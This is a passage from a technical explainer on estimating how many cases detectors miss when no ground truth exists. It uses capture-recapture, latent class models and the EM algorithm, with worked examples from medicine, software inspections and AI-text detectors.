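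The Brussels calculation omitted the factor (t − 1)/t, which approaches 1 when there are many opportunities for capture. *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) notes that the estimate needs only two consecutive counts to follow the assumed distribution, so one man's 35 arrests, for example, do not affect it. *Population size estimation based upon ratios of recapture probabilities* (2011) uses the same inequality to show that if people differ only in how often they tend to be caught, the ratio (x + 1) × f(x + 1) / f(x) never falls as x rises. In Karsdorp and colleagues' published counts, the ratio is 0.36 for x = 1, 0.86 for x = 2 and 1.64 for x = 3. If the ratio for x = 0 is no higher than 0.36, then the 4,704 people arrested once imply at least 13,000 who were never arrested.

 

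Since 4,704 people were arrested once, at least 13,000 were never arrested if the ratio for x = 0 is no higher than 0.36.

For the limit to hold, the detectors must be independent and equally sensitive for any given case. Suppose three independent detectors have sensitivities of 90%, 50% and 10%, and 1,000 cases are all equally easy to catch. Together the detectors miss 45 cases, but the formula gives a minimum of 152. In 1989 Chao published a version for unequal detectors, which also uses the number of cases each detector found alone. Detectors that specialise in different kinds of case can also push the limit above the true number. So can false alarms, because most will be on only one list and so raise f1. The inequality holds for expected counts, so chance can push the calculated limit too high when f2 is small.

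Even when every condition holds, the formula gives only a lower bound on the miss rate, so it can show that a detector is poor but not that it is good. With hard cases at 0.1, there are at least 680 true cases, so A, which caught 500, has a miss rate of at least 26%. Its actual miss rate is 50%, but the bound would also be consistent with 95%.

### Different populations, same counts

A real population could match the limit of 45 missed cases. Suppose there are 680 true cases, of which 320 are obvious enough for every detector to catch and 360 have an even chance of being caught by each detector. Those 360 spread evenly over the eight patterns, 45 in each, and the 320 obvious cases bring n111 up to 365. All seven observed counts are then the same as in the population of 1,000, but 45 cases are missed instead of 365. A's miss rate is 26% in the population of 680 and 50% in the population of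 1,000, and no analysis of the counts can distinguish the two populations.

Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, had already concluded that the total is not identified when catchability varies, unless the analyst imposes further conditions. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that the problem also arises between models that an analyst might reasonably choose. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives worked examples:

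| Capture occasions | Distributions of catchability compared | Unseen per 100 seen |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Uniform, or three groups | 22 or 15 |
| 5 | Logit-normal, or beta | 83 or 156 |

In the example with six occasions, the two distributions predict exactly the same observed data. Every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once, so uncatchable animals do not cause the problem. In the example with five occasions, both distributions are smooth curves that statisticians commonly use for probabilities. Their predicted shares of animals caught once, twice and so on differ by no more than about 0.001, so only an enormous sample could distinguish them.

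Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that the total is identified within the families of distributions that analysts commonly use. Link agrees that an analyst who knows the distribution is a beta can estimate the total. He objects that analysts seldom have grounds for choosing one family over another, and the reply doesn't provide any.

A different fitting method doesn't avoid the problem either. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) studies a model that leaves the distribution of detection probabilities unspecified and uses the full likelihood. The model's estimate of the undetected share converges to the sharpest lower limit that the data allow, so it estimates the minimum total rather than the total itself.

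Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating only the number of cases whose probability of capture exceeds some threshold. In their simulations this gave much smaller errors, even when used to estimate the whole population. But it leaves out the cases that are hardest to detect, which may be the ones that matter most to someone auditing a detector.

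### Stating the assumption and varying it

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue that analysts should choose their untestable assumption openly, justify it from knowledge of how the lists were made, and vary it. For three detectors, they replace the assumption of equal odds ratios with a number ξ, which is the odds ratio between A and B among the cases C catches divided by the odds ratio among those it misses. They then divide the formula's estimate by ξ. In the population with hard cases at 0.01, the correct ξ is about 1/107, which is so extreme that few analysts would think to try it.

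They applied this approach to deaths in the Kosovo war in 1999, using four lists that together named 4,400 people. Assuming no four-way interaction, they estimated 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval from 5,304 to 28,579. That assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and it is hard to say what would make it true. They preferred to assume that two lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent. Both organisations had interviewed refugees in similar places, and neither had tried to include or avoid the other's witnesses. This gave an estimate of 9,691 deaths, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308.

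But Human Rights Watch had chosen where to interview partly based on reports of abuses, so some positive dependence was likely. If the odds of being on the Bar Association's list were 0.9 times as high for people missing from the Human Rights Watch list as for people on it, the estimate rose to 10,534. At 0.7 times, it was 12,942. Two earlier studies using other data don't settle which figure is closest, because one estimated 8,000 deaths, lower than all of these figures, and the other 12,000, between the last two. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that analysts who can't justify any assumption should not publish an estimate.

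Dulce Rubio and Kennedy offer a weaker assumption, which can also account for recorded characteristics of the cases. With three detectors, it can be enough to assume that A and B are independent among the cases C missed, which gives n000 = n100 × n010 / n110. This formula uses only three of the seven counts, and the detectors may depend on each other in any way among the cases C caught. The assumption still fails when some cases are easier to detect than others, and for the population with 365 missed cases, the formula gives 45.

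### Software inspections with known defects

Software engineers have tested these methods on software inspections where the true number of defects was known. In an inspection, several people separately read the same document and list its defects. Each inspector is a detector, and the manager wants to know how many defects none of them found.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared six estimators using eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Some defects were mistakes made while writing the documents, and others had come to light later in development. Researchers put them back before the inspections. Six to eight software professionals at NASA read each document. Briand and colleagues then formed every possible team of two inspectors, of three, and so on, and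 applied the estimators to each team's results.

The estimates were usually too low, and far too low for small teams. The table gives the median error in the estimated total for three of the estimators.

| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal defects, equal inspectors | −36% | −28% |
| Equal defects, unequal inspectors | −45% | −34% |
| Unequal defects, equal inspectors (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

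The jackknife extrapolates the number of defects nobody found from how many would drop off the combined list if each inspector were left out in turn. Chao's estimators had smaller median errors but sometimes gave estimates that were far too high. The worst estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number.

A 28% error in the total means a much larger error in the number missed. If a document has 25 defects and three inspectors find 15 of them, an estimate that is 28% too low gives a total of 18. The manager would expect 3 remaining defects when there are 10.

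With four or more inspectors, the models that allowed for easy and hard defects had median errors between 5% and 16%. Allowing for differences between inspectors added little, but these inspectors were all experienced professionals, and it might matter more for detectors of very different kinds. Beyond about 12 defects per document, having more hardly changed the median error, as one would expect if the error came from some defects being harder to catch than others and not from chance.

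Briand and colleagues also tried correcting each estimate by the median error on the other documents. For two inspectors, this multiplied the variance of the jackknife estimate by about 3.7. Because the error differed so much between documents, the correction left severe underestimates too low and made nearly correct estimates too high.

Other experiments mostly agree. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, asked people to find spelling and grammar mistakes planted in a text, and the standard estimate was too low. Separating the mistakes that more than 40% of readers had found from the rest reduced the error. Separating those that only one reader had found made the estimate too high, so the result depended on how they divided the mistakes. In a later experiment on computer code by Runeson and Wohlin, the estimates were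 consistently too high, which they attributed to inspectors having found nearly every defect.

A review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommend the jackknife, but that there was little practical experience with it. The tests may also make the methods look more accurate than they are, because the "true" number includes only defects that somebody planted or eventually found. If the documents contained others that nobody noticed, the methods' underestimates were larger than the tests showed.

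### A dozen confirmed cases

All of these methods need enough cases to put some in each pattern they use. Suppose three detectors have 12 confirmed cases between them, with n111 = 5, n100 = 2, and one case in each of the other five patterns. The log-linear formula gives 10 missed cases. If B had also caught one of the two cases that only A caught, the estimate would be 2.5. If A and B had also caught the case that only C caught, n001 would be zero and the estimate would be zero too. If A had also caught the case that only B and C caught, n011 would be zero and the formula would give no finite estimate.

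With so few cases, some patterns will normally be empty. If the 12 cases came from the population with hard cases at 0.1, the chance that all seven patterns would contain at least one case is about 2%. Even if the seven patterns were equally common, the chance would be only 23%. A fourth detector would make empty patterns even more likely, because it would raise the number of patterns to fifteen.

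Chao's formula works better because it pools the patterns. In the example, four cases were caught once and three were caught twice, so the formula estimates that at least about 2 were missed. But it fails when no case was caught exactly twice. With four inspectors and fewer than 12 defects, it failed for this reason in 20% of Briand and colleagues' trials. The jackknife failed in only 1%, but with so few cases its estimate depends more on the method's assumptions than on the data.

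## Latent class models: inferring error rates from agreement

Unlike capture-recapture, which uses only confirmed cases, latent class models use every screened item, including unconfirmed flags and items that no detector flagged, and they allow for false alarms. They assume that each item belongs to one of two classes, true cases or non-cases, and that the class is latent, meaning nobody observes it. The analyst infers the prevalence of true cases and each detector's error rates from how often the detectors agree.

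### The link with capture-recapture

Let q be the prevalence, and let detector A have sensitivity sA and false-positive rate fA. If detectors A and B are conditionally independent, the share of items that both flag is

q × sA × sB + (1 − q) × fA × fB.

The first term covers the true cases that both detectors catch, and the second covers the innocent items that both flag. The formulas for the other patterns replace s with 1 − s and f with 1 − f for each detector that does not flag the item.

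If neither detector ever raises a false alarm, the second term is zero. A then flags a share q × sA of all items, B flags q × sB, and both flag q × sA × sB. Multiplying the first two shares and dividing by the third gives q, which is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate written as a share of items. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) treats capture-recapture as a latent class model with false-positive rates of zero. Its example is work by Goldberg and Wittes on breast cancer screening by mammography and physical examination.

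Capture-recapture also does not use the number of items that neither detector flagged, although a screening programme knows how many people had two negative results. When there are false alarms, the analyst needs that number to work out how many flags came from items that are not true cases. Otherwise, it is useful only for converting the estimated total of true cases into a percentage.

Suppose three detectors screen 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are true cases. The detectors have sensitivities of 80%, 70% and 60%, and each has a false-positive rate of 5%. The table gives the expected counts, rounded to whole items.

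| Flagged by | True cases | Other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 336 | 1 | 337 |
| A and B only | 224 | 21 | 245 |
| A and C only | 144 | 21 | 165 |
| B and C only | 84 | 21 | 105 |
| A only | 96 | 406 | 502 |
| B only | 56 | 406 | 462 |
| C only | 36 | 406 | 442 |
| None | 24 | 7,716 | 7,740 |

The analyst sees only the last column. If she treated every flag from A and B as a true case, the Lincoln-Petersen formula would give about 2,470 true cases and a sensitivity of 51% for A. To remove the false alarms first, she would have to investigate about 1,800 flagged items. A latent class model can recover the correct figures from the last column without any investigation, provided its assumptions hold.

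### Counting unknowns against data

With K detectors in one population, the unknowns are the prevalence and two error rates per detector, or 2K + 1 in total. The detectors can produce 2^K patterns of flags, but only 2^K − 1 of the counts are independent, because the total number of items fixes the last one. The next table follows Walter and Irwig's comparison. Every design with more than one detector also assumes conditional independence.

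| Design | Unknowns | Independent counts | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, one population | 3 | 1 | Two of the unknowns from elsewhere |
| Two detectors, one population | 5 | 3 | Two further constraints |
| Two detectors, two populations | 6 | 6 | Different prevalences, same error rates in both |
| Three detectors, one population | 7 | 7 | Detectors that do better than chance |
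| Four detectors, one population | 9 | 15 | Detectors that do better than chance |

With two detectors in one population, analysts have supplied the missing constraints in various ways. Capture-recapture sets both false-positive rates to zero. Analysts can also take B's two error rates from an earlier study. Many medical studies go further and treat B as perfect, which makes A look worse than it is if B makes errors.

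Having as many counts as unknowns does not guarantee a solution. For example, two populations with the same prevalence give six counts but no more information than one large population. When the counts only equal the unknowns, an analyst cannot use the data to test the model's assumptions, but four detectors give six more counts than unknowns, which the analyst can use to check how well the model fits.

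### Two detectors in two populations

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) proposed applying two tests to everyone in two populations with different prevalences. If the error rates are the same in both populations, any difference in the pattern of results must come from the difference in prevalence.

Write dA for the gap between A's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, sA − fA. A's flag rate in a population is fA + q × dA, so it changes between populations only because q changes. The covariance of A's and B's flags is the share of items that both flag, minus the product of their separate flag rates. Under conditional independence it equals q(1 − q) × dA × dB. With prevalences q1 and q2, this gives three equations:

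change in A's flag rate × change in B's flag rate = (q2 − q1)² × dA × dB

covariance in population 1 = q1(1 − q1) × dA × dB

covariance in population 2 = q2(1 − q2) × dA × dB.

The left-hand sides come from the data, and the three unknowns are q1, q2 and the product dA × dB. The ratio of the two changes in flag rate then separates dA from dB, and the flag rates give fA and fB.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. In both, a swelling above a set size after 48 hours counts as positive. One set of results came from a school district in the southern United States, the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

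| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Mantoux only | 4 | 31 |
| Tine only | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The estimated false-positive rates were 0.7% for Mantoux and 1.6% for Tine. Hui and Walter could compare their estimated miss rates with results from 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory had proved by growing the bacteria. The table shows standard errors in brackets, in percentage points.

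| Miss rate | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| Latent class estimate | 3.4% (0.7) | 3.1% (0.6) |
| Among 362 proven cases | 3.0% (0.9) | 3.3% (0.9) |

The agreement is good, which is informative because the independence assumption was doubtful here. Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine both depend on the skin's reaction to tuberculin. Both would miss a patient whose skin doesn't react. If many of the proven cases had been such patients, the two tests' measured miss rates would have been well above the model's estimates.

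In other respects this was an easy test. The 362 patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, not from a new population. The model estimates about 948 true cases in the sanatorium and only 15 in the school district, so its miss rates describe sanatorium patients almost entirely. If the tests missed more of the milder infections found outside a sanatorium, these data would hardly show it. The model also made little difference to the estimate for Tine, since treating Mantoux as perfect in the sanatorium gives a miss rate of 31 in 918, or 3.4%.

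The assumption that error rates are equal across populations may not hold, because the design requires populations that differ in prevalence. A place with more disease may also have more severe disease, which is easier to detect. Walter and Irwig cite an analysis of schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection, in which Goddard let the miss rate fall as prevalence rose because he expected heavier infections where the disease was common.

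The method is now common in veterinary medicine, where a perfect check may not exist. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* notes that the OIE, the intergovernmental body for animal health, recommends latent class models in its procedures for validating tests. The method can require a very large number of samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, calculates that it would take about 50,000 samples to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points.

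### Three detectors in one population

With three detectors, one population is enough to estimate their error rates, and the solution is simple enough to compute on a pocket calculator. Pepe and Janes (2005) derived it in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* because they thought users of latent class models were trusting software without knowing how the data led to the estimates.

The solution uses the covariances of the three pairs of detectors and one further quantity, the third central moment. To calculate this, score each flag as 1 and each non-flag as 0, subtract each detector's average score, multiply the three results for each item, and average over all items. If the detectors are conditionally independent,

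covariance of A and B = q(1 − q) × dA × dB

third central moment = q(1 − q)(1 − 2q) × dA × dB × dC.

Now divide the third central moment by the square root of the product of the three covariances, and call the result V. The gaps dA, dB and dC cancel, which leaves

V = (1 − 2q) / √(q(1 − q)).

V therefore depends only on the prevalence, and solving for q gives

q = ½ × (1 − V / √(V² + 4)).

Pepe and Janes said they had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence estimate depends on V alone. One explanation is that V is the skewness of the hidden true status, since (1 − 2q)/√(q(1 − q)) is the skewness of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability q. V is large when true cases are rare, zero when they are half of all items, and negative when they are the majority.

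A's gap follows in a similar way. Multiply the two covariances that involve A and divide by the one that doesn't. The result is q(1 − q) × dA². Let R be its square root, and let pA be the share of items that A flags. Then

sA = pA + R × √((1 − q)/q)

fA = pA − R × √(q/(1 − q)).

If detector A's flags were unrelated to the truth, A would flag the same share, pA, of true cases and of other items. The formulas put A's sensitivity above pA and its false-positive rate below pA, by amounts that depend on how strongly A agrees with the other two detectors.

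In the example of 10,000 items, A flags 12.5%, B flags 11.5%, and both flag 5.825%. The calculation has four steps.

1. The covariance of A and B is 0.05825 − 0.125 × 0.115 = 0.0439. The same calculation gives 0.0371 for A and C and 0.0322 for B and C. The third central moment is 0.0193.
2. V = 0.0193 / √(0.0439 × 0.0371 × 0.0322) = 2.67.
3. q = ½ × (1 − 2.67 / √(2.67² + 4)) = 0.10, so 10% of the items are true cases.
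4. R = √(0.0439 × 0.0371 / 0.0322) = 0.225. A's sensitivity is 0.125 + 0.225 × 3 = 0.80, and its false-positive rate is 0.125 − 0.225 / 3 = 0.05.

Repeating the last step for B and C gives their sensitivities of 0.70 and 0.60, and a false-positive rate of 0.05 for each.

Chance variation in real data can have a large effect on the estimates. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of the same 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. All three reported thickening in 34 men, and none reported it in 1,513. The estimated prevalence was 5.4%, and the estimated miss rates were 24%, 36% and 25%, with standard errors of 11, 17 and 12 percentage points. A 95% interval for the first radiologist's miss rate would run from about 2% to 45%.

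A prevalence of 5.4% means about 92 true cases. If those men had been identified, the standard error for the first radiologist would have been about 4 points. The actual standard error of 11 points is what a test on only 14 known cases would give, so not knowing which men had the condition lost most of the information the 92 cases could have provided.

The closed form is correct only if the detectors are conditionally independent, which cannot be tested using data from just three detectors. Pepe and Janes examined three hearing tests for which there was a trusted check and found that shared errors had made all three look much better than they were. They first cautioned strongly against latent class analysis with only three tests, but the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), instead calls for analysts to justify their assumptions about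 dependence, partly from biological knowledge of how the tests work.

### The EM algorithm

Most studies with more detectors, or with more than two possible answers, fit the model by computer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the usual method. In one of its examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Nobody knew the correct ratings or the anaesthetists' error rates, but either would have been easy to estimate if the other had been known. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between these two calculations.

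1. Guess which items are true cases, for example by majority vote.
2. Calculate the prevalence and each detector's error rates as if the guesses were correct.
3. Use those rates to calculate, for each item, the probability that it is a true case.
4. Recalculate the prevalence and error rates, counting an item with a probability of 0.9 as nine-tenths of a true case and one-tenth of an innocent item.
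5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. For an item that A and B flagged but C did not, the weight for a true case is q × sA × sB × (1 − sC), and the weight for an innocent item is (1 − q) × fA × fB × (1 − fC). The probability that the item is a true case is the first weight divided by the sum of the two.

A latent class model can produce a different label from the majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the prevalence is 20% and three people label an item. The first two flag it, but they also flag 40% and 30% of innocent items. The third, who catches 90% of true cases, doesn't flag it. The weights are 0.00975 for a true case and 0.0768 for an innocent item, so the probability that the item is a true case is 11%.

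Applied to the 10,000 items from the earlier example, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

| | Prevalence | A's sensitivity | B's sensitivity | C's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8.5% | 87.7% | 80.6% | 71.2% |
| After one update | 8.5% | 85.3% | 76.7% | 66.2% |
| After two updates | 8.8% | 84.4% | 75.1% | 64.4% |
| Final values | 10.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

The majority vote makes every detector look too sensitive because it counts an item as a true case only if at least two detectors flagged it. True cases caught by only one detector or by none drop out of the calculation. The updates gradually restore them. Items that only A flagged count as innocent under the majority vote, but their probability of being true cases rises to 8% after the first update of the probabilities and eventually to 19%.

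Each update improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but progress can be slow, as the table suggests. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the computation in each round grows in proportion to the number of items and the number of people labelling them, so the method is practical for large datasets.

The likelihood, which measures how well a set of values explains the data, can have several peaks, and the EM algorithm may stop at a lower one. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that this makes the quality of the algorithm's solution hard to guarantee. A common precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starting points and keep the best result. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) instead calculates a rough first estimate from the averages and covariances of the labels, much as the closed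 form does, and then uses the algorithm to refine it.

### Which class is which

The model divides the items into two classes but doesn't determine which one contains the true cases. Trying more starting points cannot solve this problem, known as label switching. Swapping the class names gives a second solution that fits equally well. In the example of 10,000 items, the second solution predicts the same eight counts with a prevalence of 90%, sensitivities of 5%, and false-positive rates of 80%, 70% and 60%. If the algorithm started from the opposite of the majority vote, it would arrive at this solution and report that each detector misses 95% of true cases.

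The analyst has to choose between the two solutions using outside knowledge, usually that the detectors flag true cases more often than innocent items. Taking the positive square root in the closed form makes this assumption. Hui and Walter need it too, because their equations also have a mirror-image solution. The choice is usually obvious, but Passonneau and Carpenter point out that if too many labellers give deliberately wrong answers, the model can't separate true labels from false ones.

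A harder problem is that the model may not find the class the analyst wants, because it finds whatever division of the items best explains the agreement between detectors. If three fraud detectors all react to large foreign payments, the classes may turn out to be "large foreign payments" and "everything else". The estimated miss rate would then be the share of large foreign payments that a detector fails to flag, and would not measure how often it misses small domestic frauds. Pepe and Janes raise a similar objection in medicine, where analysts sometimes estimate the accuracy of tests for a disease without defining the disease.

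### Priors, and when they supply the answer

Many recent studies fit latent class models by Bayesian methods. The analyst gives each unknown a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data. Combining the priors with the likelihood gives a posterior distribution for each unknown, which provides an estimate and a margin of error. A prior can also prevent label switching. *No Gold Standard Estimation of the Sensitivity and Specificity*, a study of two tests for trypanosomes (the parasites that cause sleeping sickness), allowed any sensitivity but restricted specificity to at least 50%. This excludes the mirror-image solution as long as at least one test catches more than half of the true cases.

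The influence of the priors fades as data accumulate if the model is identified. If it is not identified, as with two detectors in one population, some of that influence remains however much data is collected.

*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) gives a hypothetical example of two machine-learning classifiers. Classifier A had a sensitivity of 93% on labelled test data, but several months later its owner suspects that the incoming data have changed. Classifier B is a different type of model. Both classify 150 new items whose true labels are unknown. Both flag 40 items, A alone flags 3, B alone flags 7, and neither flags the other 100.

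There are five unknowns and three independent counts. Evans gives the prevalence a flat prior. For each sensitivity and specificity he uses a prior that carries about as much information as 24 earlier cases, 20 of which the classifier got right. The resulting estimates for A are a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 4%. But many other combinations reproduce the four counts exactly, including these:

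| Assumption | True cases | A's miss rate | A's false-positive rate | B's miss rate | B's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither raises false alarms | 50.5 | 15% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Neither misses a case | 39.8 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 7% |
| A is perfect | 43 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| B is perfect | 47 | 15% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

If the classifiers are conditionally independent and do better than chance, A's miss rate can be anything from 0% to 15%, apart from sampling error. The upper limit is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which treats all 47 of B's flags as true cases, 7 of which A missed. It is an upper limit because any false alarms among B's flags can only make A look less sensitive than it is.

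Evans's estimate of 10% lies within this range, and the priors determine where. These priors make misses and false alarms about equally likely, so the model attributes some of the ten disagreements to each. More items in the same proportions would not narrow the range. A's original miss rate was 7%, so we can't tell from the counts whether A has got worse.

The published margins of error are also too small. The standard deviation for the prevalence is 1.3 percentage points, but with a flat prior and 150 items it would be about 3.7 points even if every true label were known.

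An analyst can check how much the priors matter by refitting the model with different ones. If the estimated miss rate changes substantially despite a large sample, the data have not determined it. When prior information is weak, Evans recommends adding a second dataset with a different prevalence, which turns the analysis into the Hui-Walter design.

Labels from a trusted source can replace some of the prior information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid-Skene model to combine two language models' labels for code comments. It started the algorithm from 400 human labels and used priors that favoured correct answers over errors. With three possible labels, two labellers give 8 independent counts for 14 unknowns, so the two models' agreement alone cannot determine their error rates, and the estimates depend heavily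 on the human labels and the priors.

### Classifiers on unlabelled data

The Dawid-Skene model is a standard way to combine labels from several people or programs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when several language models label the same items and each may have its own bias. Combining labels is easier than estimating miss rates, because the combined labels can be mostly right even when the estimated error rates are inaccurate.

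In *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012), Jung and Lease estimated the accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity of ten classifiers using only the labels the classifiers produced. Each classifier came from a different team in a 2011 competition, and all ten had labelled the same 16,758 examples as relevant or not relevant. Jung and Lease then compared their estimates with scores based on 1,000 expert labels from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

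One method used the EM algorithm to infer the true labels and scored each classifier against them. Another used the majority vote as the truth. A third chose one of the ten classifiers at random for each example, treated its label as the truth, scored all ten classifiers against those labels, and averaged the scores over 1,000 repetitions.

For three of the four measures, the estimated scores correlated highly with the scores from expert labels. Random sampling typically did as well as the EM algorithm and significantly better than the majority vote.

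Estimated miss rates can correlate highly with the true rates and still be wrong. If three classifiers truly missed 20%, 40% and 60% of relevant examples, estimates of 5%, 10% and 15% would correlate perfectly with the true rates. The success of random sampling suggests that this matters here, because that method treats a randomly chosen classifier's mistakes as the truth and so can't be expected to produce miss rates at the right level. The ten classifiers were also unlikely to be independent. The teams' task was to combine judgments from crowd workers, so a mistake that many workers made could pass into several classifiers.

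## When detectors err together

Capture-recapture and the basic latent class model both assume that detectors err independently. Many groups of detectors have something in common that breaks this assumption, as Jung and Lease's ten classifiers probably did. When detectors miss the same cases, both methods tend to underestimate the miss rate.

### Why detectors share misses

Detectors that examine the same evidence will all fail if the evidence isn't there. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, reanalysed data on 320 feverish patients at a hospital in north-east Thailand. Each patient had five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. One was culture, an attempt to grow the bacterium in a laboratory, and the other four checked for antibodies in the blood. An infected patient who has not yet produced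 antibodies will probably test negative on all four.

Some cases are hard for almost any detector. Keddie and colleagues point out that severe disease is often easier to detect than mild disease, whatever the test. Tests can also err together on people without the disease, because another parasite may cause false positives on several of them.

Detectors trained on the same data can also miss the same kinds of cases. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors of AI-written text, including two from the company Pangram. Open Pangram is a freely available classifier trained on labelled examples, and Pangram 4 is a commercial product. A third detector, Binoculars, uses no labelled examples and scores a text by how well language models can predict its words.

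Visokay and colleagues measured how much the detectors' misses overlapped by running them on RAID, a benchmark of texts known to come from language models. The correlation between misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if two detectors miss exactly the same texts, was 0.43 for the two Pangram detectors and 0.27 for Open Pangram and Binoculars. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. Visokay and colleagues excluded Pangram 4 from their main estimates because treating it as independent would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

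Detectors of different kinds can still miss the same texts. On 400 English texts from another benchmark, the correlation between Open Pangram and Binoculars was 0.48, higher than the 0.38 between the two Pangram detectors. Text length did not explain the shared misses. Among RAID texts of similar length, the correlation between Open Pangram and Binoculars was still 0.26, so separate estimates for short and long texts would leave nearly all the dependence.

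### How shared misses raise both sensitivities

The earlier covariance formula for easy and hard cases applies to dependence from any source. It can also be written as

A's estimated sensitivity = A's true sensitivity × (actual overlap / overlap expected under independence).

The same factor multiplies B's estimated sensitivity, so dependence inflates both estimates but leaves their ratio correct.

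Visokay and colleagues' benchmark results show the size of the error, because the origin of every text is known. The next table compares the true sensitivities with those implied by the overlap alone. AITDNA is a benchmark of English essays and scientific texts, and the table uses the 258 texts that people wrote with help from a language model.

| | RAID | AITDNA |
|---|---|---|
| AI-involved texts | 2,891 | 258 |
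| Caught by both detectors | 1,670 | 88 |
| Expected if independent | 1,512 | 83 |
| Open Pangram's true sensitivity | 72% | 94% |
| Open Pangram's estimated sensitivity | 80% | 100% |
| Binoculars' true sensitivity | 73% | 34% |
| Binoculars' estimated sensitivity | 80% | 36% |

On RAID, Open Pangram's estimated miss rate would be 20% instead of 28%. On AITDNA it would be zero, because Open Pangram caught all 88 of the texts that Binoculars caught, although it missed 15 others. The correlation on AITDNA was only 0.18, but that is the highest possible for two detectors with such different sensitivities. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the error in an estimated miss rate is small.

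In a latent class model, shared misses can also distort the estimated false-positive rates. A true case that every detector misses looks like a non-case. If only one detector catches a true case, the model may count that catch as a false alarm.

### Different models of dependence can fit the same data

A model can include the dependence between detectors' errors, but Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that if it assumes the wrong kind of dependence, its estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased. With only a few detectors, the usual measures of fit may not reveal which kind is right.

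Two kinds of dependence illustrate the problem. In a finite mixture model, every detector catches some of the true cases for certain, and the remaining cases are subject to error. In a Gaussian random effects model, difficulty varies smoothly from case to case along a bell curve. Suppose three detectors screen 10,000 items. All three flag 365 items, each of the six patterns with one or two flags contains 45 items, and 9,365 items have no flags. These are the counts from the earlier example with 500 easy and 500 hard cases, with the unflagged items added. At least three models reproduce all eight counts exactly:

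| Model | Prevalence | Each detector's sensitivity | Each detector's false-positive rate | True cases missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 5.2% | 89% | 0.4% | 1 |
| Finite mixture | 6.8% | 74% | 0% | 45 |
| Gaussian random effects | 10.0% | 50% | 0% | 365 |

The estimated miss rate is 11%, 26% or 50%, depending on the model. Investigators could rule out the first model if they checked the 635 flagged items and found that all were true cases. That check would not help them choose between the other two, which differ only in how many true cases are among the unflagged items.

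In Keddie and colleagues' analysis of the melioidosis data, the best-fitting model allowed the antibody tests to depend on each other among both infected and uninfected patients. Models that allowed dependence in only one of those groups fitted nearly as well. But one of them estimated a sensitivity for culture that differed from the best model's by 7 percentage points, and another estimated a specificity for one antibody test that differed by 9.

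### Simulation studies of dependence models

Researchers can test these models on simulated data, where they know the true error rates. Keddie and colleagues simulated 500 people, half of them infected, who each took five tests. One test, modelled on culture, was independent of the others and had a specificity of 99%. The other four were antibody tests, each with a specificity of 90%. All five had a sensitivity of 65% for a typical infected person.

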